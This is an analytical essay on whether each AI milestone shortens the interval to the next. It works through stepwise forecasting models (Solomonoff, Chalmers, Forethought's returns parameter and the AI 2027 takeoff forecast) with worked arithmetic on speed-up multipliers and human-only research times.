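# Does each AI milestone bring the next one sooner? Stepwise models of progress from AGI to superintelligence

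## What it means for one milestone to speed up the next

Stepwise models of AI progress divide the path from present-day systems to superintelligence into a few milestones and estimate the time between them. These estimates are difficult to make because AI has become a tool for building AI. Researchers have used it to find better training methods, design faster ways to multiply matrices and write code for new systems. They can therefore use a system that reaches one milestone to help reach the next.

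Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument does not cover how long each step would take. Ord includes in the same family both cases where the loop only multiplies the speed of progress by some factor and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

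One milestone can speed up the next in two senses. The next step can take less time than it would have taken without AI, or less time than the previous step took. The first can be true without the second. AI that matches skilled people across the board could make the work towards superintelligence go far faster than human researchers could manage alone, but that work could also be so much harder than anything before it that it still takes longer than reaching human-level AI did. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which sets out the feedback argument before disputing it, describes a loop in which each step of progress "makes the next steps easier and so faster". AI Impacts seems to mean faster than the previous step, since it adds that each step would be only a little faster than the last.

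Scott Alexander gave a plain-words version in 2023 on his blog Astral Codex Ten, in a review of a report by Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Alexander describes three worlds. In one of them past AI progress does nothing for future progress, and the field moves at a constant rate. In another the help builds up gradually: an early coding assistant does perhaps 1% of the work of creating a new AI, later systems do 5% or 50%, and a system that can do anything humans do could by definition do all of it. The remaining world has a sudden jump, where some single insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond. (Oddly, the gradual world is ahead of the sudden one at every point, because researchers who have had AI help all along get to the insight sooner.)

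Alexander writes that in the gradual world, early stages should take slightly less time "than we would naively expect", and later stages much less. This compares each stage with a naive expectation rather than with the previous stage. For example, we might naively expect a late stage to take forty years. If AI cut that to ten, the stage could still last longer than the one before it.

### The quantities involved

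A milestone is a defined level of AI capability that marks the end of a step. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) begins with a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Two common later milestones are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly all cognitive tasks about as well as skilled humans, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Forecasters define these milestones differently. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires only median human ability for AGI but requires ASI to outperform large groups of experts. The interval is the calendar time between two successive milestones.

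Progress towards a milestone has two broad sources. One is compute, the computing power that developers use to train AI, run it and carry out experiments. The other is software progress, getting more capability from the same computing power through better algorithms, data and training methods. In image recognition, for example, Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the leading system in 2012, has since fallen by about a factor of three every year. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because improvements there feed back into AI development faster. A better algorithm can go into the next training run almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach production at scale.

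Human-only time is how long a step would take if human researchers did the work without help from advanced AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it more precisely with a thought experiment in which humanity has just built the superhuman coder and must build the next system without using it. The number of researchers and the supply of hardware stay fixed, and no training run may use more computation than the one that produced the coder. The human-only time for this step is the number of years the researchers would need. Nobody is going to run this experiment, so every figure for human-only time is a judgement about a hypothetical situation.

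The speed-up multiplier is how many times faster research goes with AI help than without it. If five weeks of work without AI would bring as much software progress as one week with it, the multiplier is 5. It describes the pace of research as a whole, which can rise much less than the speed of a single task, such as writing code. If the multiplier stays constant between two milestones, the interval between them is the time humans would need without AI, divided by the multiplier.

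### Four comparisons

In a hypothetical case, researchers need 2 years to get from today's systems to AGI, without significant help from AI. The step from AGI to ASI is much harder and would take the same researchers 12 years on their own. With AGI's help the research goes four times faster, so the step takes 3 years. Whether AGI "sped things up" depends on whether those 3 years are compared with the 12 years the same step would have taken without AGI or with the 2 years the previous step took.

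| Comparison | Result in the invented case |
|---|---|
| A step with AI help, against the same step without it | 3 years against 12, so AI made the step faster |
| The distance left after a milestone, against the whole path from the start | 3 years left out of 5, so ASI is nearer |
| One interval, against the interval before it | 3 years against 2, so the interval grew |
| The interval if the first milestone comes early, against the interval if it comes late | These numbers do not settle it |

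In this case, AI help cut the wait for ASI from 12 years to 3, which was still longer than the 2-year wait for AGI. The second step required six times as much work as the first, and the researchers worked only four times faster. Any multiplier above 1 would have made the second step shorter than it would have been without AI help, but only a multiplier above 6 would have made it shorter than the first step.

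The least demanding of these comparisons is between a step with AI help and the same step without it. The step counts as faster whenever AI helps on balance, even if the multiplier is 1.1.

Once a milestone is reached, less of the path remains, even if AI contributes nothing to further progress. But the remaining distance can be a misleading guide to the remaining time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI stands today, to 1, the limit of what the current research paradigm allows. It places AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8, so AGI is well over halfway to ASI. In the model, however, progress gets harder as the limit approaches. Without AI feedback, research advances at a quarter of its starting pace at the AGI mark and a twenty-fifth at the ASI mark. AGI then arrives after 24 years and ASI after 96, which means three quarters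 of the time to ASI comes after AGI.

Burtsev chose these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast. He picked the 24 years to put AGI near 2050, roughly where some expert surveys place it. He then adds feedback at different strengths and keeps everything else fixed, which shows how an interval can be shorter than it would be without feedback, without necessarily being shorter than the interval before it.

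With weak feedback, AGI takes about 21 years and the step from AGI to ASI takes 53. That second step would take 72 years without AI help, but even with help it is two and a half times as long as the first. With feedback six times stronger, the two steps take 12.9 and 11.8 years. Stronger settings give 8.4 years and then 2.7, and the top of Burtsev's range gives 4.5 years and then less than six months. AI help shortens the second step at every feedback strength, but whether that step is shorter than the first depends entirely on how strong the feedback is, and Burtsev says no direct empirical estimate of that exists.

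The claim that intervals shrink therefore needs its own argument, and some forecasters make one. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, supposed in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, that the jump from GPT-4 to AGI might take four years, and expected that the jump beyond AGI could be much faster once AGI automated AI research. This assumes that the multiplier will grow faster than the difficulty. Genewein and colleagues treat the matter as open. AI adds to the research effort while each further advance demands more of it, and the difference between the two growth rates is hard to measure at the start. AI Impacts leans against the claim on general grounds, because positive feedback loops are common but very few run fast enough and far enough to dominate anything.

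The remaining comparison holds the two milestones fixed and varies the date of the first. If AGI came in 2028 instead of 2040, would ASI follow sooner after it or later? This question compares two possible histories, rather than the AGI-to-ASI interval with the one before it. The answer seems to depend largely on why AGI came early. In the runs with varying feedback just described, the earliest AGI always goes with the shortest interval, because the same feedback drives both. Davidson finds a similar pattern for another reason. In his summary of the report, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he notes that if AGI needs much less computation to train than he assumed, the final climb to full automation is also significantly faster.

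But Burtsev also compares three ways of organising AI research, and the pattern does not hold there. Under global competition, rival blocs put in 50% more effort than the participants in an open research ecosystem and reach AGI sooner, after 9.0 years rather than 9.75. They then take about 4.4 years to reach ASI, while the open ecosystem takes only 2.8. The blocs' extra effort brings AGI forward but does not strengthen the feedback loop that leads to ASI, which is slower because improvements pass between blocs less freely and take twice as long to feed back into further research.

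### Why the length of the interval matters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known classification of these speeds in 2014. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that he measured "takeoff" as the clock time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI. He called it slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. The review also describes more gradual views, in which the transition takes years and people can use that time to watch what is happening, develop safety measures and adapt their institutions.

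What people can do between two milestones depends mainly on how much calendar time they have. Three years is enough to test a system, find out how it fails and perhaps pass a law, whether the previous step took two years or ten. A multiplier of 4 can be converted into calendar time only if we know how long the step would take humans alone. The length of the previous interval still matters in practice, because regulators and safety teams base their pace on it, and their procedures may be useless if the next step takes a tenth of the time.

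Ord worries that AI could accelerate the growth of capabilities more than it accelerates safety research, deliberation inside companies and the public's understanding, so that this protective work falls behind even if all of it goes faster than before. He adds that larger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harmful effects of moderately powerful systems. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, warns that years of progress could be compressed into months or less, with new dangers arriving much faster than society can adapt. Its proposals include a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, which would deliberately lengthen the interval between milestones. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*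 (2025) argues that decisions, many of them hard to reverse, would come in quick succession and leave little time for each.

The choice of starting point also matters. In his Open Philanthropy report, Davidson mostly measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could automate all of them. He thinks the larger disagreement is about this period before AGI, when AI is below human level overall but already has an enormous impact. On this view, someone who waits for AGI before preparing would miss a good part of the useful time.

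Outsiders may have even less time, because rapid gains can happen inside a laboratory before anyone deploys the result. If the developer in the hypothetical example keeps its AGI in-house for a year and ASI still arrives 3 years after AGI, everyone else has 2 years between the AGI's release and ASI.

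## The arithmetic of a stepwise model

Both intervals in the hypothetical case above come from one division. Number the steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write D(k) for the human-only time of step k and m(k) for the speed-up multiplier during that step. The interval is then

T(k) = D(k) / m(k)

That gave 2 / 1 = 2 years for the step to AGI and 12 / 4 = 3 years for the step to ASI.

The multiplier will probably rise during a step, as better systems come into use before the next milestone. The formula still works if m(k) is the multiplier's average over calendar time. Suppose a step needs 12 human-only years, and researchers do the first half of the work at twice the human-only pace and the second half at six times. The halves take 3 years and 1 year, so the step takes 4 years and the average multiplier is 3. The simple average of 2 and 6 is 4, which is too high because researchers spend three of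 the four years on the slower half.

Whenever m(k) is above 1, T(k) is below D(k), so the step takes less time than it would have taken without AI. To compare one interval with the next, divide the second by the first:

T(k+1) / T(k) = [D(k+1) / D(k)] ÷ [m(k+1) / m(k)]

The first bracket is difficulty growth, the factor by which human-only time rises from one step to the next. The second is the factor by which the multiplier grows. The next interval is shorter only if the multiplier grows by a larger factor than human-only time does. In the hypothetical case, the ratio is 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5.

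This condition depends on how much the multiplier grows from one step to the next, not on its size. If AI speeds up one step 50 times and the next 100 times, but the second step is three times as hard, the second step takes 50% longer than the first. If the steps are equally hard, a rise in the multiplier from 1 to 1.2 is enough to shorten the interval.

### Steps that never get harder

The best-known sequence of shrinking intervals goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In Ord's retelling, AI takes over the work that keeps computing speeds doubling. Each doubling makes the digital researchers twice as fast, so they need half as long for the next one. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year and the third half a year. Each doubling uses half of the time left before the 4-year mark, so infinitely many fit into 4 years.

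In the formula, D is 2 years at every step, while m takes the values 1, 2, 4 and 8. The whole result depends on D staying constant.

The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), uses different numbers and is slightly more complex. It assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years with human researchers alone, and every two years once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. In the first of its two equations, the research community grows as money buys more artificial researchers. In the second, the logarithm of computing power per dollar rises at a rate proportional to the size of the community. The assumption about difficulty is in the second equation, which implies that every doubling takes the same amount of work, namely four years' work by a community of the original size.

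Solomonoff's equations reach infinity after anywhere from under 5 years to more than 21, depending on how fast people spend money on the machines. At the rate of spending he thought reasonable, they take about 11 years. He expected the equations to break down before that point, but thought the research community could grow at least a hundredfold first. He also acknowledged a weakness in the model, which was that the fall in computing costs had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. For those not yet discovered, he wrote, we have only a faith based on past performance.

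Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this assumption on the Extropians mailing list in November 1996. Hanson, an economist, had suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky (1996) replied with the shrinking sequence. If computing power doubles every two years of the researchers' subjective time, it goes to infinity four years after the researchers reach human level, and he thought this would outpace the difficulty of any task, however it scaled. Hanson (1996) answered the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument to show that a doubling takes two subjective years.

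Hanson's argument seems stronger. Yudkowsky's argument is meant to work for any task, but it assumes that one task, doubling computer power, never gets harder. Ord points out that sustaining Moore's Law, the long-run doubling of computing power, has taken more and more labour and capital.

Weakening the model in a different way changes the result surprisingly little. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) let computer speed grow more slowly with knowledge than Solomonoff's exponential. Growth still became infinite in finite time until he weakened the relationship so far that speed rose only in proportion to knowledge. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) showed that if the rate of growth equals the current level raised to any power above 1, growth still becomes infinite in finite time, but later as the power gets closer to 1.

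### Steps that get harder

If each doubling needed three times as much work as the one before, Solomonoff's intervals would lengthen from 2 to 3 to 4.5, and so on. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) has a toy model with the same numbers, in months. It starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first doubling of software efficiency needs 2 papers, so it takes 2 months, and the same hardware can then run two researchers. The second doubling needs 6 papers, which take two researchers 3 months, and the third needs 18, which take four researchers 4.5 months. Progress fizzles out because the work per doubling grows faster than the number of researchers.

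In the other version of the toy model, the second doubling needs 3 papers instead of 6. Two researchers write them in 1.5 months, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the infinite series of doublings takes 8 months in total. Steps get harder in both versions, but they get shorter only if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time. If it exactly doubles, every step takes 2 months.

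Forethought measures the returns to research with a single number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. We can use r to work out how each interval compares with the one before.

Let E be cumulative effort and A the efficiency of AI software. If each doubling of E gives r doublings of A, then A is proportional to E^r. If there is a milestone at every doubling of A, researchers have to raise E by a factor of 2^(1/r) to get from one milestone to the next. The work in a step is the increase in E, which is (2^(1/r) − 1) times its starting value. Each step starts with E at 2^(1/r) times its value at the start of the previous step, so the difficulty growth, the factor by which the work increases from one step to the next, is also 2^(1/r).

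For the multiplier, suppose that research speed rises in proportion to efficiency. Then m doubles at every milestone, and each interval is longer or shorter than the last by the factor

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The factor is above 1 when r is below 1, and below 1 when r is above 1. As r gets very large it approaches one half, which is the sequence of 2 years, 1 year and half a year again. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for a different quantity, the power to which efficiency enters the growth equation. The threshold is at 1 for both.)

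The table illustrates the formula with five steps and a first interval of 1 year. The definition of r is Forethought's, but the number of steps and the length of the first interval are arbitrary, so the table is not a forecast.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× | |
| Interval in years, r = 0.7 | 1 | 1.35 | 1.81 | 2.44 | 3.28 | about 9.9 |
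| Interval in years, r = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Interval in years, r = 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | about 2.8 |

At r = 0.7, the fifth step would take human researchers about 52 years without AI. With AI, they work 16 times faster and finish it in 3.28 years, though it is still the longest of the five steps. All five steps would take the same researchers about 83 years without AI, so AI saves them more than 70 years even though no interval is shorter than the one before it.

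Intervals can also lengthen while progress stays very fast. In Forethought's example, r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, then the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Despite the slowdown, these five doublings multiply the capacity of AI software about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Forethought suggests, very roughly, that this may be similar to the yearly improvement of leading AI systems at the time of writing, though growing hardware also contributed to that improvement.

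Starting every row at 1 year makes the rows easy to compare but hides part of the effect of r. If all three fields started with the same amount of past research, say one year's work at the starting pace, the first doubling would take 1.69 years at r = 0.7, 1 year at r = 1 and 0.41 years at r = 2. Five steps would then take about 16.7, 5 and 1.2 years in total, a much wider spread than in the table.

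The assumption about research speed may also be wrong. Higher efficiency lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same hardware, but twice as many researchers may do less than twice as much, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If doubling efficiency made research only 1.41 times faster, intervals would shrink only for r above 2, and every interval in the last row of the table would be 1 year. Solomonoff, by contrast, argued in an afterthought to his paper that a machine with n times the capacity would have much more than n times the scientific productivity, because the parts of one large machine would share information far better than human colleagues can.

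Whether the intervals shrink depends on r and on how strongly research speed responds to efficiency, neither of which can be derived from the arithmetic. Forethought cites estimates of r for real software, some above 1 and some below.

### Chalmers's argument and the question of time

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the most careful version of Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that, unless something like a disaster or a deliberate decision to stop prevents it.

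These levels look like milestones in a stepwise model. The argument for the last step is about what systems can build, not whether the steps get shorter. AI+ creates a more intelligent system, which creates a still more intelligent one, and so on. Each system exceeds its creator by at least a fixed amount, δ, so enough increases add up to AI++.

For the chain to continue, each system must be able to build a better successor than its own creator could have built. Chalmers derives this from his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising place to attack it. If the thesis is false, a 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after that.

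The proportionality thesis therefore does assume something about difficulty, namely that the next improvement never moves out of reach of the systems that have to make it. It does not assume that the improvement takes any particular amount of work, so it puts no limit on D(k) or T(k). A chain can satisfy the thesis whether its steps take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years or 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that ever smaller increases in intelligence can converge to a limit. Chalmers replied that the definitions rule this out, because every increase is at least δ. That answers McDermott's point about the size of the increases, but nothing in the definitions limits how long a step takes. Every step could meet the minimum increase and still take twice as long as the last.

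Chalmers notes that the conclusion of his argument for AI++ leaves out the words "soon after". To restore them, he adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than our brains, so the steps from AI+ onwards are likely to be much faster than the step from humans to AI+.

In the formula, this premise raises m, which is enough to make each step take less time than it would take humans. But Chalmers's conclusion compares later steps with an earlier one, so it also requires D to rise by less than the hardware advantage. Because that advantage arrives only once, later steps can still slow down as D keeps rising. Suppose humans need 10 years to build AI+, the new hardware makes research ten times faster, and each step is 1.5 times as hard as the last. The first step after AI+ takes only 1.5 years, but the next five take about 2.3, 3.4, 5.1, 7.6 and 11.4 years, so the sixth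 takes longer than the 10 years humans needed to build AI+. For the intervals to keep shrinking, the hardware would have to improve by a factor of more than 1.5 at every step, which brings back Solomonoff's model and its assumption.

Chalmers treats that model as a separate argument for a "speed explosion", which could happen with or without an intelligence explosion. He thinks the two explosions work well together. If a machine can produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent within two subjective years, and its successors can always do the same, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. Here too, each generation takes the same two subjective years.

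Chalmers's claim about time is quite modest. By "soon after" he means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. A step of 25 years from AI+ to AI++ would fit his claim even if the previous step had taken 5. The total time also depends on the number of steps. He suggests that the proportionality thesis might need to hold for only a limited number of increases, such as 100, if they are enough to reach superintelligence. At one year each, 100 steps would take a century, which is too long even for "within decades".

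The argument gives some reason to expect superintelligence after AI+, if we accept the proportionality thesis. It gives no reason to expect shrinking intervals.

### The choice of milestones

A more basic objection to stepwise models is that the intervals depend on where we choose to put the milestones. If we put the later ones closer together, the intervals will shrink even if progress has not sped up. *Against the singularity hypothesis* begins its definition of accelerating-growth claims with this point, which requires them to first specify the quantity that grows.

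Ord gives chess as an example. Researchers usually measure chess programs by Elo rating, and on that measure progress has been roughly linear. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Linear growth in Elo rating is therefore exponential growth in strength. Ord thinks it is unclear which measure better describes progress in chess.

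The choice of milestones changes the intervals between them. On the usual scale, a 400-point Elo advantage corresponds to odds of ten to one. If chess programs gain 400 points every ten years, they reach milestones set 400 points apart at ten-year intervals. If the milestones are instead set at odds of 10, 20, 30 and 40 to one against the starting program, the intervals are 10 years, then about 3, 1.8 and 1.2. Progress can therefore appear steady or explosive depending on the milestones, even though the programs and the dates they were built are the same.

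We can do the same with the table above. At r = 0.7, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. But if we instead mark equal additions on the same curve, from 8 times the starting efficiency to 16, 24 and 32 times, the intervals shrink from about 2.4 years to 1.8 and then 1.5, so the fizzle looks like acceleration.

In Solomonoff's paper, progress accelerates even though the second interval between milestones is no shorter than the first. He allowed about ten years to get from a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability to machines that match the whole computer science community, and then about eleven years to get to machines far beyond that community. But if we solve his equation for those eleven years, the first doubling of the research community takes about 5.3 years and the next three take 2.8, 1.4 and 0.7. Whether the intervals shrink therefore depends on where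 we put the milestones.

Chalmers concedes that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He answers that we should use only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive idea of intelligence. This helps to rule out absurd scales, but it is not clear that we can choose by intuition between a measure and its logarithm, which is the only choice at issue in the chess example.

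A defender of the stepwise model seems to have a good reason to count in doublings of efficiency. I. J. Good's feedback loop is about the growth of research ability, and efficiency determines how much AI research a given stock of hardware can do. But nobody has measured how many doublings separate AGI from ASI. With efficiency doubling every year, ASI follows AGI by 5 years if they are 5 doublings apart and by 15 years if they are 15 doublings apart.

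Some results do not depend on the scale used to measure progress. Ord shows that taking the logarithm of a measure can turn exponential growth into linear growth. But if the measure reaches infinity in finite time, so does its logarithm, because the logarithm grows without bound whenever the measure does. He doubts that real feedback loops grow this way, since each trip round the loop probably takes some minimum time. The comparison between a step with AI help and the same step without it also does not depend on the scale, because the two milestones are the same in both cases.

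The total time between two fixed end points, such as the first superhuman coder and the first ASI, does not depend on how many milestones a forecaster puts between them or on what scale the forecaster uses. The end points must be defined by what systems can do, as these two are. "An Elo rating of 3,000" is a usable end point because it fixes how often a program beats a given opponent, but "twice as intelligent as a human" has no definite date until someone specifies what a system must do to reach it.

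The end point needs a more precise definition if the intervals are growing than if they are shrinking. In the table, adding a sixth doubling at r = 2 moves the total only from 2.8 years to 3.0, so a forecaster could be vague about what counts as superintelligence and still get nearly the same date. At r = 0.7, the sixth doubling takes 4.4 years and moves the total from 9.9 years to 14.3.

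## A full calculation: the four milestones of the AI 2027 takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a number for every D and every m in the formula, which makes theirs the most explicit stepwise forecast. They published it in April 2025 as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which the fictional company OpenBrain automates its coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence by December. They take the March date as given and estimate how long the remaining steps would take if the computing power used for training stopped growing. Their median estimate is about a year for work that would take human researchers more than a century.

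In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Lifland said that the forecast influenced how far apart he and his co-authors placed the milestones in the story, but that it mainly explained their reasoning. They made few changes to the story because re-timing it would have been a lot of work.

### The milestones and the published results

The full definition of a superhuman coder covers speed and computing requirements as well as skill. The company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research, including choosing experiments.

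A superintelligent AI researcher is defined as one that surpasses the company's best human researcher by twice the skill gap between its best and median researchers, measured on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the best researcher is worth three median ones, the superintelligent AI researcher is worth nine of the best. ASI has to pass a similar test at every cognitive task, compared with the best and median professionals in the whole field.

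| Milestone | Speed-up multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% range) | Published median interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 years |
| ASI | 2,000 | | |

The human-only times allow for diminishing returns, and the multipliers allow for the shortage of computing power for experiments.

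### How long humans would need

The 4 years come from a list of cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher or very close to one, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. They give a 25% chance that it lacks some research skills but could learn them from new training tasks, such as replicating a paper or predicting the result of an experiment, using no more computation than its original training. Humans would need about 2 years to build those tasks.

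In another 30% of cases the extra training would take much more computation, so researchers would first have to make their algorithms more efficient. In the remaining 30% the obstacle is scientific, for example a learning method that needs too much data. In either case, the forecast allows about 5 years, with a range of 2 to 15. It gives years rather than decades because researchers overcame many similar barriers in the past decade. This seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about problems that nobody has identified yet.

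The 19 years come from a formula that starts when AI can do the work of the company's median researcher, which in the story happens around the time of the superhuman coder or slightly earlier. The takeoff forecast guesses that by then the field will have done 10 years' worth of research at its 2025 pace, and that humans would need 5 more to build a superhuman AI researcher. Total research therefore grows from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5.

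The gap to the superintelligent researcher is by definition twice as large on a logarithmic scale. If each doubling of total research always buys the same number of doublings in skill, total research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice over:

D = 15 × (15/10)² − 15 = 18.75 years

The 19-year result is very sensitive to the guess that humans would need 5 years. If they needed 10, the formula would give 20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years. The forecast's range for this guess is 1 to 25 years. For those two values the formula gives 2.3 and about 394 years, close to the published range of 2.3 to 380, so nearly all the uncertainty in the result comes from this guess.

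The same guess implies that returns to research are high. The AI 2027 takeoff forecast expects the multiplier to rise about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, while total research grows by a factor of 1.5, or about 0.6 doublings. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of about 4, though this counts doublings of the multiplier rather than of software efficiency. Davidson's best guess in 2022 was 2, and according to the forecast he had since lowered it to 1.2. The forecast defends its higher figure by arguing that Davidson mostly measures how much cheaper old capabilities become, which misses new capabilities that older methods might never have reached at any price.

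For the step to ASI, the takeoff forecast reuses the formula with another guess, the number of jumps needed, where one jump is the gap between a superhuman and a superintelligent researcher. Getting as far ahead of the whole field as the superintelligent researcher is ahead of one company's staff takes a bit less than one jump, and extending that skill to every cognitive task takes about half a jump, so the forecast uses 1.5 jumps in total. Each jump multiplies total research by 2.25, so 1.5 jumps raise it from 33.75 years to about 114, a difference of 80 years. The simulation draws both guesses from wide distributions and gives a median of 95 years.

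The upper end is a million years because the number of jumps is an exponent, and its range goes up to 7.5. That many jumps would take nearly 15,000 years even if each multiplied total research by only 2.25, and the factor is larger in many of the simulated cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a million years is probably too high, but they add that software progress on fixed hardware could conceivably slow down that dramatically before it reached ASI. A range from 2.4 years to a million barely constrains the human-only time for this step, so the median of 95 years deserves very little weight.

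### How much AI would help

A superhuman coder might write code 100 times faster than people do, but the forecast has research as a whole going only 5 times faster. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next. The 5 comes from guesses about how a company could use almost unlimited coding labour:

| Effect | Factor |
|---|---|
| Giving the most important project most of the chips | 1.5 to 3 |
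| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less computing power on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 |
| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that copies of one system share | 0.8 to 1 |

The largest factor arises because faster coding lets a team make better use of extra chips. If a company today gave one team all its chips instead of a fifth of them, the team might go only 1.5 times faster, because many chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If writing the code took almost no time, the team could go nearly 5 times faster. Multiplying all the factors gives about 5.8 (90% range 3.4 to 10), which Kokotajlo and Lifland round down to 5.

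The AI 2027 takeoff forecast applies the same method to the superhuman AI researcher and gets 417, which it rejects as too high. Because the estimate of 5 rests on the same kind of breakdown, the forecast lists this result as a reason to think the true value is below 5.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast uses two other methods in place of the 417. One begins with a company where everyone works 30 times faster on the same chips, which leaves a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thinking. The forecast cites two informal polls on how much computing power matters. One was a Twitter poll about having ten times more computing power, which got 185 answers. The other was a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that with a tenth of the computing power they would work at 60% of their current speed.

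They lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work depends more on computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. (The formula they print gives 26%, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.) Thirty times 22% is about 7.

They multiplied the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, and by roughly a half for shared blind spots. The result is 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139. The 2.5 comes from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company of researchers as good as its best would go 6.25 times faster than a company of its median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root of 6.25 because they assumed that a real company is halfway between the two.

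The other method uses an earlier survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The employees imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast, and estimated that this would speed up AI progress 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled that mean, because software accounts for only about half of progress, and multiplied it by 2.5 again. They got 24, with a 90% range of 5 to 112.

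They were surprised that the two methods agreed so well, and settled on 25. But both results include the same factor of 2.5 from eight people. Without it, both are about 10, which is still close agreement, though each number could easily be several times higher or lower. The five employees also estimated separate effects, such as better debugging and better priorities. Multiplied together, these came to about 14, well above their direct estimate of 5. Breaking a speed-up into parts seems to inflate it, which is another reason to doubt the coder's multiplier.

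The eight friends' answers also affect the later multipliers. Their median estimate was that staff with the best "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, would make research go 3.25 times faster than staff with median taste would. Two such gaps multiply to about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. The same reasoning gives a further factor of about 18 for the step to ASI, but Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced it to 8 because they expected diminishing returns, which brings the multiplier to 2,000.

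### From the inputs to the intervals

The multiplier rises during each step, so we need its average. According to a footnote in the forecast, the interpolation is exponential, which means that the multiplier grows by equal factors over equal stretches. The footnote does not specify whether these are stretches of work or of calendar time.

Suppose they are stretches of work. If a step starts at multiplier a and ends at b, the multiplier is a(b/a)^x when a share x of the work is complete. Adding up the time for each small piece of work gives

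T = D(1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

If they are stretches of calendar time, the formula is T = D ln(b/a) / (b − a). The table compares both with the published medians.

| Step | By share of work | By calendar time | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 0.40 years | 0.32 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 0.30 years | 0.19 years | 0.3 years |
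| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 0.16 years | 0.11 years | 0.16 years |

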